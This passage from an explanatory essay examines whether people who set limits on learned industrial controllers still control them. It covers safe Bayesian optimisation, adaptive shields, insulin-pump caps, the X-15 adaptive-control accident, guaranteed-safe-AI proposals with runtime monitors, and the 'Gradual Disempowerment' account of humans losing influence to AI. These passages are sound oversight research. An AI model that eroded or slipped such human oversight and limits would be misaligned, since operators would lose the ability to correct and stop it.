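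Operators also tighten limits to deal with temporary problems, such as a faulty instrument. According to Guerlain's team, cited by Elnawawi and colleagues, conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten to restore the limits. Each limit left too tight can take away one degree of freedom from the controller, meaning a quantity it could otherwise vary independently. If operators have fixed six of its eight settings, the controller can optimise only the other two.

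In *Switching off*, the control consultant Boder describes a refinery where this process was almost complete. Staff had switched off a large optimiser that sat above several controllers, and had left it off for a long time. Boder investigated and found that operators had gradually tightened most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of those on product quality and equipment, until there was almost nothing left to optimise. The operators were in effect choosing the setpoints themselves again, although the numbers still appeared on the screens as limits.

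Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. But he is one consultant, and plants presumably call him when something is wrong, so his experience is weak evidence of how often well-run plants have the problem. Ranjan and Kaisare note in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control* that few studies have tried to measure the difficulties operators have with these controllers. The refinery evidence establishes that operators can override an optimiser through its limits, but not how often they do so by accident.

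An operator who knows every limit may still not know which ones the controller will drop first. Limits on settings are hard in these controllers, but limits on measured quantities are usually soft. When the controller can't meet all of them, it drops the lowest-ranked ones first, according to Elnawawi and colleagues. Someone has to choose that ranking, and it matters most when the plant is under strain. If a product's purity ranks above a vessel's temperature and the controller can't meet both limits, it will let the vessel exceed its temperature limit to keep the product pure. An operator who then tightens the temperature limit will only make the recorded violation larger.

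Setpoints can serve the same purpose as limits. Krebsbach and Musliner describe a refinery unit in which a control loop responds to a falling temperature by adding hot catalyst. When a blower failed and the unit lost half its air, the temperature fell for a different reason, and more catalyst would have cooled the unit further. The official procedure told operators to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint so that the loop would not add catalyst. Operators could use a false target this way only because they understood the loop's rule. It would be much harder to work out which false target to enter for a neural network that retrains every day.

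Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues warn in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that operators who lack that understanding may switch the controller off whenever its moves puzzle them, or leave everything to it and blame it for every problem.

Some sites let operators change only a few essential limits and lock the rest. Boder notes that this stops operators from tightening the limits until the optimiser has no room to optimise, and that it forces engineers to fix a controller that operators keep switching off. But it also prevents good operators from using what they know about the plant. Most plants leave the limits unlocked.

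## What happens when the limits are tuned automatically too?

Software can also change the limits, and then there is no operator to ask why, as there would be after a manual change. The table separates four cases.

| How the limits change | What software decides | What people still write |
|---|---|---|
| People widen them as trust grows | Nothing | Each new limit |
| Software adjusts them within outer bounds | The limit at each moment | The outer bounds, the rule for adjusting and its assumptions |
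| Software learns them from records or demonstrations | The limits themselves | The choice of records and the kinds of limit to look for |
| A language model drafts them | The first version | The request, the source documents and the corrections |

Google's 2018 plan for its cooling controller is an example of people widening the limits. Gamble and Gao wrote that the boundaries would expand as the technology matured, but gave no test for maturity. If a manager raises the ceiling to 48°F because the system has run safely for months at up to 45°F, the first warm week will test temperatures those months didn't cover. A more careful manager would raise it by half a degree and check the results before deciding on the next step.

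### Widening the limits by experiment

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, turns this caution into an algorithm. Berkenkamp and colleagues later extended it to tune the gains of controllers. The user supplies a first setting that is known to be safe and a threshold that performance must never fall below. From the trials so far, a statistical model predicts the performance of every untried setting, along with a standard deviation for the uncertainty. The program may try a setting only if

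predicted performance − β · standard deviation ≥ threshold

The number β sets how pessimistic the prediction is. Suppose the program is tuning the gain of a valve controller whose score must stay at or above 60. For a gain of 2.5, the model predicts a score of 75 with a standard deviation of 5. With β = 4, the pessimistic score is 75 − 4 × 5 = 55, so the program may not try that gain. It tries 2.3 instead, closer to the settings it knows. If the result confirms the prediction for 2.5 and reduces the standard deviation at that gain from 5 to 3, the pessimistic score there rises to 63, and the program may now try it. Repeated trials expand the safe region in this way.

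With β = 2, the program could have tried 2.5 immediately, so the choice of β matters a lot. In the theory, β depends on B, an upper bound on the RKHS norm, which measures how sharply performance can vary between settings. If the norm is small, performance varies smoothly, so results at one gain help predict performance at nearby gains. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that setting B too high makes the program overcautious, while setting it too low can lead the program to try unsafe settings.

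Fiedler and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, object that users have no good way to find B. Mathematicians understand the norm well, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no practically relevant case in which anyone has derived a value for B from realistic knowledge about a machine. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), an invalid bound led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments, and nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such a bound.

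The repair that Fiedler and colleagues propose, LoSBO, replaces B with two numbers that an engineer can interpret. One is the largest possible measurement error, E. The other is the steepest slope, L, which is the most that performance can change per unit of the setting. If a trial at gain K₀ gave the score y, the program may try gain K when

y − E − L · |K − K₀| ≥ threshold

Suppose a gain of 2 scored 80, the error is at most 2, and the user has entered a maximum slope of 20 points per unit of gain. The program may then try gains between 1.1 and 2.9. If 2.9 scores 84, the upper limit rises to 4.0. But if the true slope can reach 50, the score at 2.9 could have been as low as 33. If the user had entered 50, the program could have tried only gains between 1.64 and 2.36 in the first step.

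This is an improvement because an engineer can argue about a slope. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) points out that both numbers are unknown and that the slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Controller gains make this especially hard, because performance often changes gently over a wide range and then collapses when the loop becomes unstable. The steepest slope may therefore lie in the region nobody has tested. The paper instead estimates the norm from data, deliberately erring on the high side, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. That removes one guess, but the proof needs its own assumptions, which somebody has to check against the machine.

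### A proof that holds while its numbers change

SafeOpt chooses which settings to try. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the shields described earlier. An ordinary shield relies on a fixed model, which has to be cautious if engineers know little about the plant. An adaptive shield starts with the cautious model and permits more actions as measurements arrive.

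Their main example is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The controller commands an acceleration, but the train's actual acceleration differs from it in an unknown way:

actual acceleration = θ · command + φ

Here θ is the fraction of the command that takes effect, and φ is a constant push, such as one from a slight downhill slope. If the strongest braking command is B (not the bound in SafeOpt), the train can count on braking at θ · B − φ, using the lowest value of θ and the highest value of φ that the evidence allows. From speed v it therefore needs a distance of

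v² / (2 · (θ · B − φ))

to stop. Take a train at 30 m/s with B = 1 m/s², and ignore the delay between commands. Before any measurements, the engineers are sure only that θ is at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.1 m/s². The shield must then reserve 750 metres. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.05, it needs to reserve only about 530 metres, so the train can keep its speed for another 220.

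Feng and colleagues prove once, before the train runs, that the shield is safe for every set of bounds that contains the true values. The software can then insert new bounds without anyone redoing the proof. They also require that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Otherwise, tighter bounds on the train's braking could reveal that it was already too close to stop in time.

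The bounds come from noisy measurements, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic. Here too, an engineer writes a rule for turning measurements into bounds and proves it statistically sound. A learning program may decide when to use the rule and how to allocate the permitted risk, but it can't replace the rule with an unsound one.

People still write much of such a shield, including the stopping point, the equation of motion, the size of the measurement noise and the assumptions about the unknown quantities. In the train example, one assumption is that θ and φ don't change. The software accepts a new bound only if it is tighter than the old one. If leaves on the rails later reduce θ to 0.6, the train needs about 820 metres to stop, but the shield still reserves only 530 metres. The proof remains correct because it doesn't cover brakes that get worse.

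In a variant of the example, the slope of the track varies from place to place. The shield uses slope measurements from nearby track, so it needs a limit on how much the slope can change per metre. This limit is the same kind of number as L in LoSBO. A railway could get its limit from a track survey, but L can't be justified that way because nobody can measure how untested gains perform.

### Caps on a self-tuning insulin system

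OpenAPS is an open-source system that people with diabetes use to automate their insulin pumps, adjusting the flow of insulin based on readings from a glucose sensor. The user enters personal settings, such as the background flow and how far one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose. Sensitivity to insulin changes with illness, exercise and hormones, so a function called Autosens estimates it from recent readings and scales these settings up or down. By default, the scaling factor must stay between 0.7 and 1.2.

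For a user with a background flow of 1 unit an hour, Autosens can therefore set it anywhere from 0.7 to 1.2 units. It can lower the flow by more than it can raise it, which makes sense because an overdose can become dangerous within hours. If an infection raises the user's need to 1.5 units, Autosens stops at 1.2. The rest of the system can still respond to high glucose readings, but the user has to decide whether the basic settings need to change.

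These caps are relative, so they work only if the base value they multiply is right. A user who enters 2 units an hour by mistake gets a range of 1.4 to 2.4, all of it too high. The base value also has to stay fixed. If a self-tuning program could raise a setting each day by 20% of the previous day's value, it could more than double the setting in four days without exceeding its cap.

An absolute ceiling guards against both problems. *OpenAPS features*, part of the documentation for the related phone app AndroidAPS, describes a maximum for the insulin still active in the body. Above it, the loop stops dosing until the amount has fallen. The documentation suggests starting with a maximum equal to the average mealtime dose plus three times the highest background flow. Someone who averages 5 units with a meal and has a highest background flow of 1 unit an hour would start with a maximum of 8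 units.

The app also has a hard limit that depends on the type of patient: 3 units for a child, 7 for a teenager, 12 for an adult, 25 for an insulin-resistant adult and 40 during pregnancy. The suggested 8 units would be allowed for an adult but not for a teenager. Selecting "insulin-resistant adult" from the menu more than doubles the adult limit, so this choice can matter more than anything Autosens does afterwards. The patient or a doctor can check the choice without knowing how the algorithm works, because it describes the patient.

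### The X-15 and a cap that was too high

A well-justified cap can still fail to protect the machine. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew in the 1960s. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted its own gains. High gains made the aircraft follow the pilot's commands closely, but gains that were too high made it oscillate. The MH-96 monitored small oscillations at the frequencies where instability would first appear. It raised the gain while they stayed below a threshold and lowered it when they exceeded the threshold.

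The system worked well for years. It flew 65 times, and NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) judged the aircraft better than the other two X-15s, which had fixed gains, for flights out of the atmosphere. Engineers could also design the system without precise knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the X-15's controls during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading, reached its peak altitude of 266,000 feet and entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was diving upside down, and oscillations in the MH-96 prevented the pilot from pulling out. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, and the pilot died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace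 accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The gain had a fixed minimum and maximum. But the highest stable gain depended on the control surfaces' effectiveness (how strongly they acted on the aircraft), which changed enormously during a flight. Suppose, to simplify, that the aircraft oscillates when the gain multiplied by the effectiveness exceeds 10. In thin air, where the effectiveness is 10, a maximum gain of 1 is just safe. Lower down, where the effectiveness is 50, any gain above 0.2 causes oscillation, but the fixed maximum still allows gains up to 1.

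Near the edge of space, the controller raised its gains to the maximum because the control surfaces had almost no effect. It was supposed to lower the gains as the air thickened, but play in the mechanical linkages delayed this. Large commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillations that the controller was meant to detect, so that it raised the gain when it should have lowered it. NASA reports that this happened right after the spin on the last flight.

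The range of gains was also a compromise. During development, engineers had found that high gains would make the tail vibrate, and the filter that prevented this caused oscillations of its own. They found an acceptable solution only after lowering both ends of the range. The maximum was therefore chosen because of a different danger from the one that arose in 1967. A maximum that fell as the air thickened would have suited re-entry better, but it would have required air data or a model of the aircraft, which the adaptive design was meant to make unnecessary.

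In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstructed the flight in a simulation for *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted to about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and the MH-96's gains oscillated. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a proof of stability and accounts for how far the control surfaces can move. Under the same conditions, the aircraft recovered and completed its manoeuvre.

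Their conclusion that a modern controller would have flown all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights safely goes further than their evidence. They had no recorded data from the crash and worked from the radio transcript, they assumed the 80% loss, and their simulation did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin. A later review, summarised by NASA (2015), also found causes that no control algorithm would have removed. A motor in a newly added experiment had produced electrical arcing at high altitude, a modified cockpit instrument did not show which mode it was in, and ground staff did not tell the pilot about faults they could see. The simulation does support the narrower conclusion that the rule for adjusting the gains, and not just the electrical fault, helped to make the aircraft unrecoverable.

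### Learning limits from what operators did

With SafeOpt, OpenAPS and the X-15, people knew which quantity they were limiting. When they don't, a program can infer the limits from the behaviour of skilled operators, who often avoid dangerous situations without being able to list them. The program assumes that the operators were pursuing a known goal, such as low energy use, and compares what they did with what they would have done if nothing had restricted them. Where they repeatedly passed up a command that would have served the goal better, the program looks for a limit that would explain it.

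Several different limits can usually explain the same behaviour. Suppose the operators of a cooling plant never let the water get warmer than 44°F during a humid summer, although warmer water would have saved energy. The records fit at least three explanations.

| Possible limit | Why operators would have stopped at 44°F | Would it allow 47°F on a dry winter day? |
|---|---|---|
| Water at most 44°F | The limit applies directly | No |
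| Indoor humidity at most 55% | Warmer coils remove less moisture from the air | Yes |
| Pumps at most 70% of full speed | Warmer water has to flow faster | Yes, if the building needs little cooling |

All three limits predict the same commands in summer, so more summer records won't settle the question. The program needs records from days when the limits predict different commands, or somebody has to ask the operators. Imposing all three limits would be cautious, but it would give up savings the operators might have accepted.

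Programs therefore need a rule for choosing, such as preferring the smallest set of limits that makes the records likely. The designer chooses that rule and the list of candidate limits. If indoor humidity isn't on the list, the program can't find a humidity limit and may report a water-temperature limit instead.

The goal the program assumes the operators had matters just as much. If they kept the water at 44°F out of habit and never thought about energy, the program will mistake the habit for a limit. The old rules that BCOOLER replaced never varied the condenser-water setpoint, so a program that learned from their records could conclude that any other setpoint was forbidden. The program can also miss a real limit. If the operators never had an energy-saving reason to approach a dangerous state, their records don't show that they would have avoided it.

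A program can also use logs to widen a limit that people have already written, as with the shields that Heck and colleagues built from logged decisions. In their example with states A and B, a safe shield can allow the harmful action in either state but not in both. The program's choice of state can depend on which logged decisions it processes first, so two identical plants could end up with different limits under the same rule because their records were in a different order.

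### Limits drafted by a language model

A language model could write many of the limits. BCOOLER's team needed long discussions with facility managers to produce its 83 limits. An engineer could instead give a model the equipment manuals, the plant's sequence of operations and its list of sensors, and get a draft within minutes. The draft might well include limits that a manager would forget, such as a minimum condenser-water temperature that the plant never came near under its old control rules.

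The draft might also include a minimum from the manual of a similar chiller, or a figure in Celsius for a sensor that reports Fahrenheit. A shield would enforce a wrong number as strictly as a right one. An engineer can check each limit quickly if it comes with the passage it is based on. Comparing the draft with the old rules' records, as BCOOLER's team did with its own list, would help find limits that are too tight.

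Finding a missing limit is harder, since a reviewer tends to check what is in the draft. Software could help by searching for unusual situations that the draft permits, such as very cold condenser water on a mild night with one pump running, and showing them to the manager one at a time. The manager would then judge the plant's behaviour, which BCOOLER's managers found easier than listing violations in advance. If the manager only skims the draft and signs it, a human approval is on file, but there may be nobody who can explain why a particular number is there.

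### Approving a range of changes in advance

All of these methods ultimately depend on human choices, but some of those choices are much easier to explain than others. A doctor can discuss a cap of 20% more insulin with a patient, and a railway can point to its track survey, but few SafeOpt users could defend their value of B. The X-15 shows that an explanation also has to address the right danger, so it helps if someone outside the design team examines the explanation before the machine changes.

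The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for this, which applies to medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan for a device that uses AI should have three parts:

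- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The guidance, which the FDA reissued in August 2025, also covers software that updates itself without human review. A change outside the plan may require a new application. The law also prevents a series of small approved changes from becoming the baseline for new devices. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device because it resembles an older one, the comparison must use the older device as it was before any changes under its plan.

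Few manufacturers use such plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Of these plans, 72% reported all four elements the study looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an assessment of the changes' impact and a way of notifying users.

A change plan may also cover much less than a reader would expect. In February 2026, the FDA cleared Medtronic's SmartGuard, an insulin controller that adapts its dosing every five minutes, together with a change plan. The only planned changes named in the FDA's published summary (2026) are connections to other devices. SmartGuard's adaptation is part of the cleared device, and users choose a glucose target of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL. The plan does not describe any widening of the algorithm's limits, so this case gives no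 evidence of how well the FDA's approach would control such a change.

The same format would suit a cooling plant. An operator could write a rule allowing the ceiling on water temperature to rise from 45 to 47°F in half-degree steps. Each step would require a month without a violation, including some hot days, and a successful switch to the fixed rules from the new temperature. A failed test would return the ceiling to its previous value, and engineers would compare every step with the plant as it ran at 45°F. Software could carry out the steps by itself, but someone outside the project team would first have to accept the reasons for stopping at 47°F and for treating a month as long enough.

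## Do the people who set the limits still control the system?

A manager who sets a ceiling of 45°F on a plant's water temperature affects what the learned controller does, but people disagree about whether this amounts to control. Some argue that setting limits gives people firmer control than watching the machine did. Others argue that the people who build the models and choose the default values now make the important decisions. Still others think it depends on whether the plant and its staff together still respond to human reasons.

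### The case that limits keep people in control

Gamble and Gao wrote in 2018 that Google's operators "retain full control of the operating boundaries". They meant that operators decided what the system was not allowed to do, even if they did not understand or approve each command. There is a good case that setting the limits is enough. A limit applies to every command, however fast the program works, while an operator who vets commands gets tired and goes off shift. The operator can change a limit without knowing anything about neural networks. Engineers can test whether the controller keeps to the limit, and with a good enough model they can prove that it does. Similarly, a company that gives an employee a payment card with a £500 limit keeps control of its money without approving each purchase.

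Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend this argument to AI systems in general. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, has three components besides the AI itself:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

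The shield for the water tank has a model of the flows, a rule against overflowing or running dry, and a verifier, which is a program that works out the safe commands. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier checks what it does.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade a system's world model, specification and verifier on separate scales. BCOOLER's neural networks would reach only level 1 of 5 as a world model, because they are a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Its written limits would reach about level 3 of 7 as a specification. The verifier should reach at least level 8 of 10, where engineers know how much they have left unchecked. Engineers can't get that figure from BCOOLER's margin of one standard deviation, so by this standard the plant's limits came with no guarantee.

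They argue that testing alone can't provide a guarantee, since testers may miss a serious fault. They compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a developer who wants a proof has to write down every assumption it needs, and that regulators and the public can then challenge those assumptions. They would ideally have society decide the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation. On this view, a written limit gives people more control than an operator's instinct does, because outsiders can read the limit and dispute it.

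Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this idea through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). One of the programme's original aims was to show AI running physical systems under mathematical guarantees, but it has moved away from this. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less point in paying a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA later cancelled a planned second funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It is now funding eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware.

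Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, still lists industrial process control and water treatment as possible later uses. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller whose joint behaviour is certified, which is essentially a Simplex design. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI progress and did not report that guarantees for physical systems had failed. But plant operators probably shouldn't count on a ready-made method from this programme soon.

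### The case that the judgement has moved

Ammann also warns that as verification by proof grows in scale, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to check carefully. BCOOLER's safety margin and 15-minute horizon, for example, were not on the operators' list of limits. A default value, such as the cap of 1.2 on OpenAPS's scaling factor, can matter just as much, because many users never change it. Managers and patients may have every right to ask for a different number, but first they have to know that the current one exists and what it does.

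Critics of formal guarantees doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety on its research agenda, but notes that sound models based on physical laws "remain challenging to construct". Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty.
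- If an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model.
- Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them.

The first reply comes with a formula. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

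(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a controller that makes 288 decisions a day, the proof guarantees only a 75% chance of a day without a violation if ε is 0.1%. To guarantee a 90% chance for a whole year, ε has to be about one in a million. Engineers can't easily establish so low a figure from operating records. Even if the model were right in all of a year's roughly 105,000 decisions, they could be 95% confident only that ε was below about 1 in 35,000. With ε at that limit, the proof guarantees only a 5% chance of another year without a violation. The true chance may be much higher, but the engineers would need better evidence about the model to show this.

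The reply about dangerous plans doesn't cover ordinary accidents, since a stuck thermometer can mislead even a simple controller in a plant that nobody has modelled well. The point about stated assumptions is the most persuasive, but stating an assumption helps only if it is read by someone who can judge it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such a person may be hard to find. The paper discusses process plants where a computer does the routine work and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Skills decline without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years only watching the plant may control it like a beginner and make it oscillate. Taking over also requires more skill than routine operation, because something has usually gone wrong by then. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift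 to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for this.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator also can't check a computer's decisions in real time when it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. At Equinix, Benitez declared dashboards "dead" because workers have no time to look at them, so some companies may no longer expect operators to check even the results.

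Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. Suppose a heat exchanger slowly fouls and the controller runs the pumps faster to keep the water at 45°F. The pumps run at 60% of full speed in March and 85% in June, while the temperature log shows 45°F throughout. In August they reach 100%, and the water starts to warm. A controller that retrains every day may also learn to treat the higher pump speeds as normal. Bainbridge recommends that the automatic system also look for unusual changes. In this example, that would mean an alarm on pump speed.

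*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page discussion of earlier research and does not cover controllers that learn or people who set limits. Applying it to them also assumes that setting a good limit takes much the same knowledge as running the plant. This is plausible, because BCOOLER's managers relied on experience to recognise a bad situation. In most cooling plants, however, setpoints already came from fixed rules, so operators had less manual skill to lose. The skill at risk there belongs to the engineers who write and revise the rules.

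*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger loss of control, over economies, cultures and states. These serve people partly through voting and consumer choice, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI takes over that work, people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system deliberately seeks power. They also argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

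Two of these pressures could also affect an industrial plant, although the claim is not about industrial controllers and a cooling plant that stays below its ceiling is no evidence for or against it. The first pressure is competition, because companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that don't. For example, a data-centre operator that keeps its coolant two degrees colder for safety has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. The second is that people stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace. A company that plans to buy a learned controller may stop training engineers to write control sequences years before the controller arrives.

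*Gradual Disempowerment* describes an effectively irreversible loss, while a plant's owner can usually go back to the old rules, at some cost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The loss of skill in a single plant doesn't require such progress, because it could happen with the controllers already in use.

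### Testing a limit for meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which they also applied to automated driving.

The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so its behaviour would change to match if those reasons or the facts were different. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action, so people who only set limits could meet both.

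Nobody can apply the tracking test to the 45°F ceiling without knowing the reason for it. Suppose a manager chose 45°F because warmer water would leave the air in a clinic too humid for the patients.

| Situation | What the ceiling permits | What the manager would want |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summer day | Water up to 45°F | The same |
| Dry winter day | Water up to 45°F | Warmer water, to save energy |
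| Very humid day, with the air in the clinic already damp | Water up to 45°F | Colder water |
| Supply sensor reads 2°F too low | Water up to 47°F | Water up to 45°F |

The ceiling matches the manager's reason only in the first case. In the second it wastes energy, and in the last two it fails to protect the patients. The controller responds to a thermometer reading that usually accompanies dry air. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background.

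A limit on indoor humidity would track the manager's reason better. The staff can also make up for a poor limit. If someone notices the damp air and lowers that limit the same afternoon, the plant and its staff together still respond to the manager's reason, but they don't if nobody checks the limit until the annual review.

The tracing test can fail even when everyone is competent. The manager knows what the ceiling is for but may believe the water never gets warmer than 45°F. The developer knows that the program leaves a margin of one standard deviation, so the water will sometimes exceed the limit, but assumes the manager has accepted this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap in the military, between programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but don't feel responsible for its use and commanders who feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. The plant's developer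 could prevent this misunderstanding by telling the manager how often the water is likely to exceed 45°F and asking whether that is acceptable.

These conditions do not settle whose reasons count or how closely the system must respond to them, so a plant could track its owner's wish for lower bills but not its patients' comfort. Tracing also needs only one person with the right understanding. If that person works for the vendor and resigns, the plant may fail the test the next day with no change to its equipment or software. The conditions are still useful in practice, because a manager can go through a list of limits and ask what each one is for and who understands its effects.

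### Where the three answers part

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that differ from plant to plant. If people can list the possible harms in advance, limits can cover them, and Gamble and Gao's claim is strong. Listing them is realistic for a water tank, but BCOOLER's managers found it very difficult for a whole cooling plant. Operators who can't list the harms can permit only what has already worked, as Lazic and colleagues did when they took the range for each setting from past operation. But the settings interact. With twelve settings, each at the top or bottom of its range, there are 4,096 combinations, and the plant may have run in only a few of them.

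Control also depends on whether the person who sets a limit can foresee its effect, including whether a ceiling will become the usual temperature. Operators could test this easily. Before raising the ceiling to 46°F, the manager might predict that the water will be one degree warmer on mild days and no warmer on hot ones. Engineers would compare the prediction with a simulation or the next month's data. If such predictions usually come true, the manager controls the plant, but if they don't, someone who understands the model should help set the limits.

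People also need to be able to revise a limit before harm is done. Entering a new number takes seconds, but noticing that the old one is wrong and agreeing on a replacement may take weeks. Water that warms by 0.1°F a minute uses up a two-degree margin in 20 minutes, so in an emergency staff need to be able to switch off the learned controller at once. Revising the limit can work for slower harms, such as damp or wear. Revision is harder when software adjusts the limits itself, because a value may change again before anyone finishes investigating it.

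Finally, the power to switch off the learned controller is of little use if nobody can run the plant without it. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge considers a reliable automatic response necessary, and argues that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In a data centre whose coolant could pass its limit in half a minute, no operator could take over in time, so the people in charge would need fast automatic rules and engineers who can still maintain them.

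### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, normally the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its abilities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

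These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as critical infrastructure and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force.

The safe halt is probably the most demanding requirement for a cooling plant, because the plant can't simply stop and the provider would have to plan for a working fallback. The power to override single outputs is less useful when a program sends 288 commands a day. Article 14 does not specifically require anyone to justify a temperature limit, a safety margin or a choice of sensor, although the Act's separate rules on risk management may lead a provider to examine them.

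Under other articles, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial, an exception similar to the FDA's change control plans. A plant owner who widened a limit beyond the provider's plan might therefore have to show that the system still complies.

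Many learned controllers may fall outside Article 14. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk class covers safety components, and the Act's preamble gives the example of systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A program whose failure could endanger people or property might qualify, but one that only saves energy in a plant with separate protection may not.

### What CISA and its partners recommend

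*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) deals more directly with plants. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means programmable systems that interact with the physical world, including building management systems. The guidance is voluntary.

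The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. Where AI changes the control logic, operators should add points where people can step in, using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. They should also set thresholds for returning to control without AI and log the AI's decisions separately from those of human users. Contracts should require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products and to let the operator switch them off. To preserve their skills, staff should practise checking AI output against other instruments and their own senses.

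A plant that followed this advice would avoid several of the problems Bainbridge described. But the agencies don't say how to choose a threshold, who must approve a change to it, or what reasons that person must record. They also suggest that, as operators gain experience, safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to the detection of increasingly sophisticated faults. This may catch problems that a fixed number would miss, such as the fouled heat exchanger. However, anyone can read a limit of 45°F, while few people would examine the training data and sensitivity setting that a learned fault detector depends on.

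### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers safety systems in process industries such as chemicals, oil and gas. The standard itself is voluntary, but regulators commonly treat it as good practice. Under it, engineers analyse the hazards and decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk. Its central idea is independent protection, which means keeping the safety system separate enough from ordinary control that a fault in one does not disable the other. At a gas plant, for example, a separate sensor, logic unit and valve might shut down a vessel when its pressure gets too high, whatever the learned controller commands.

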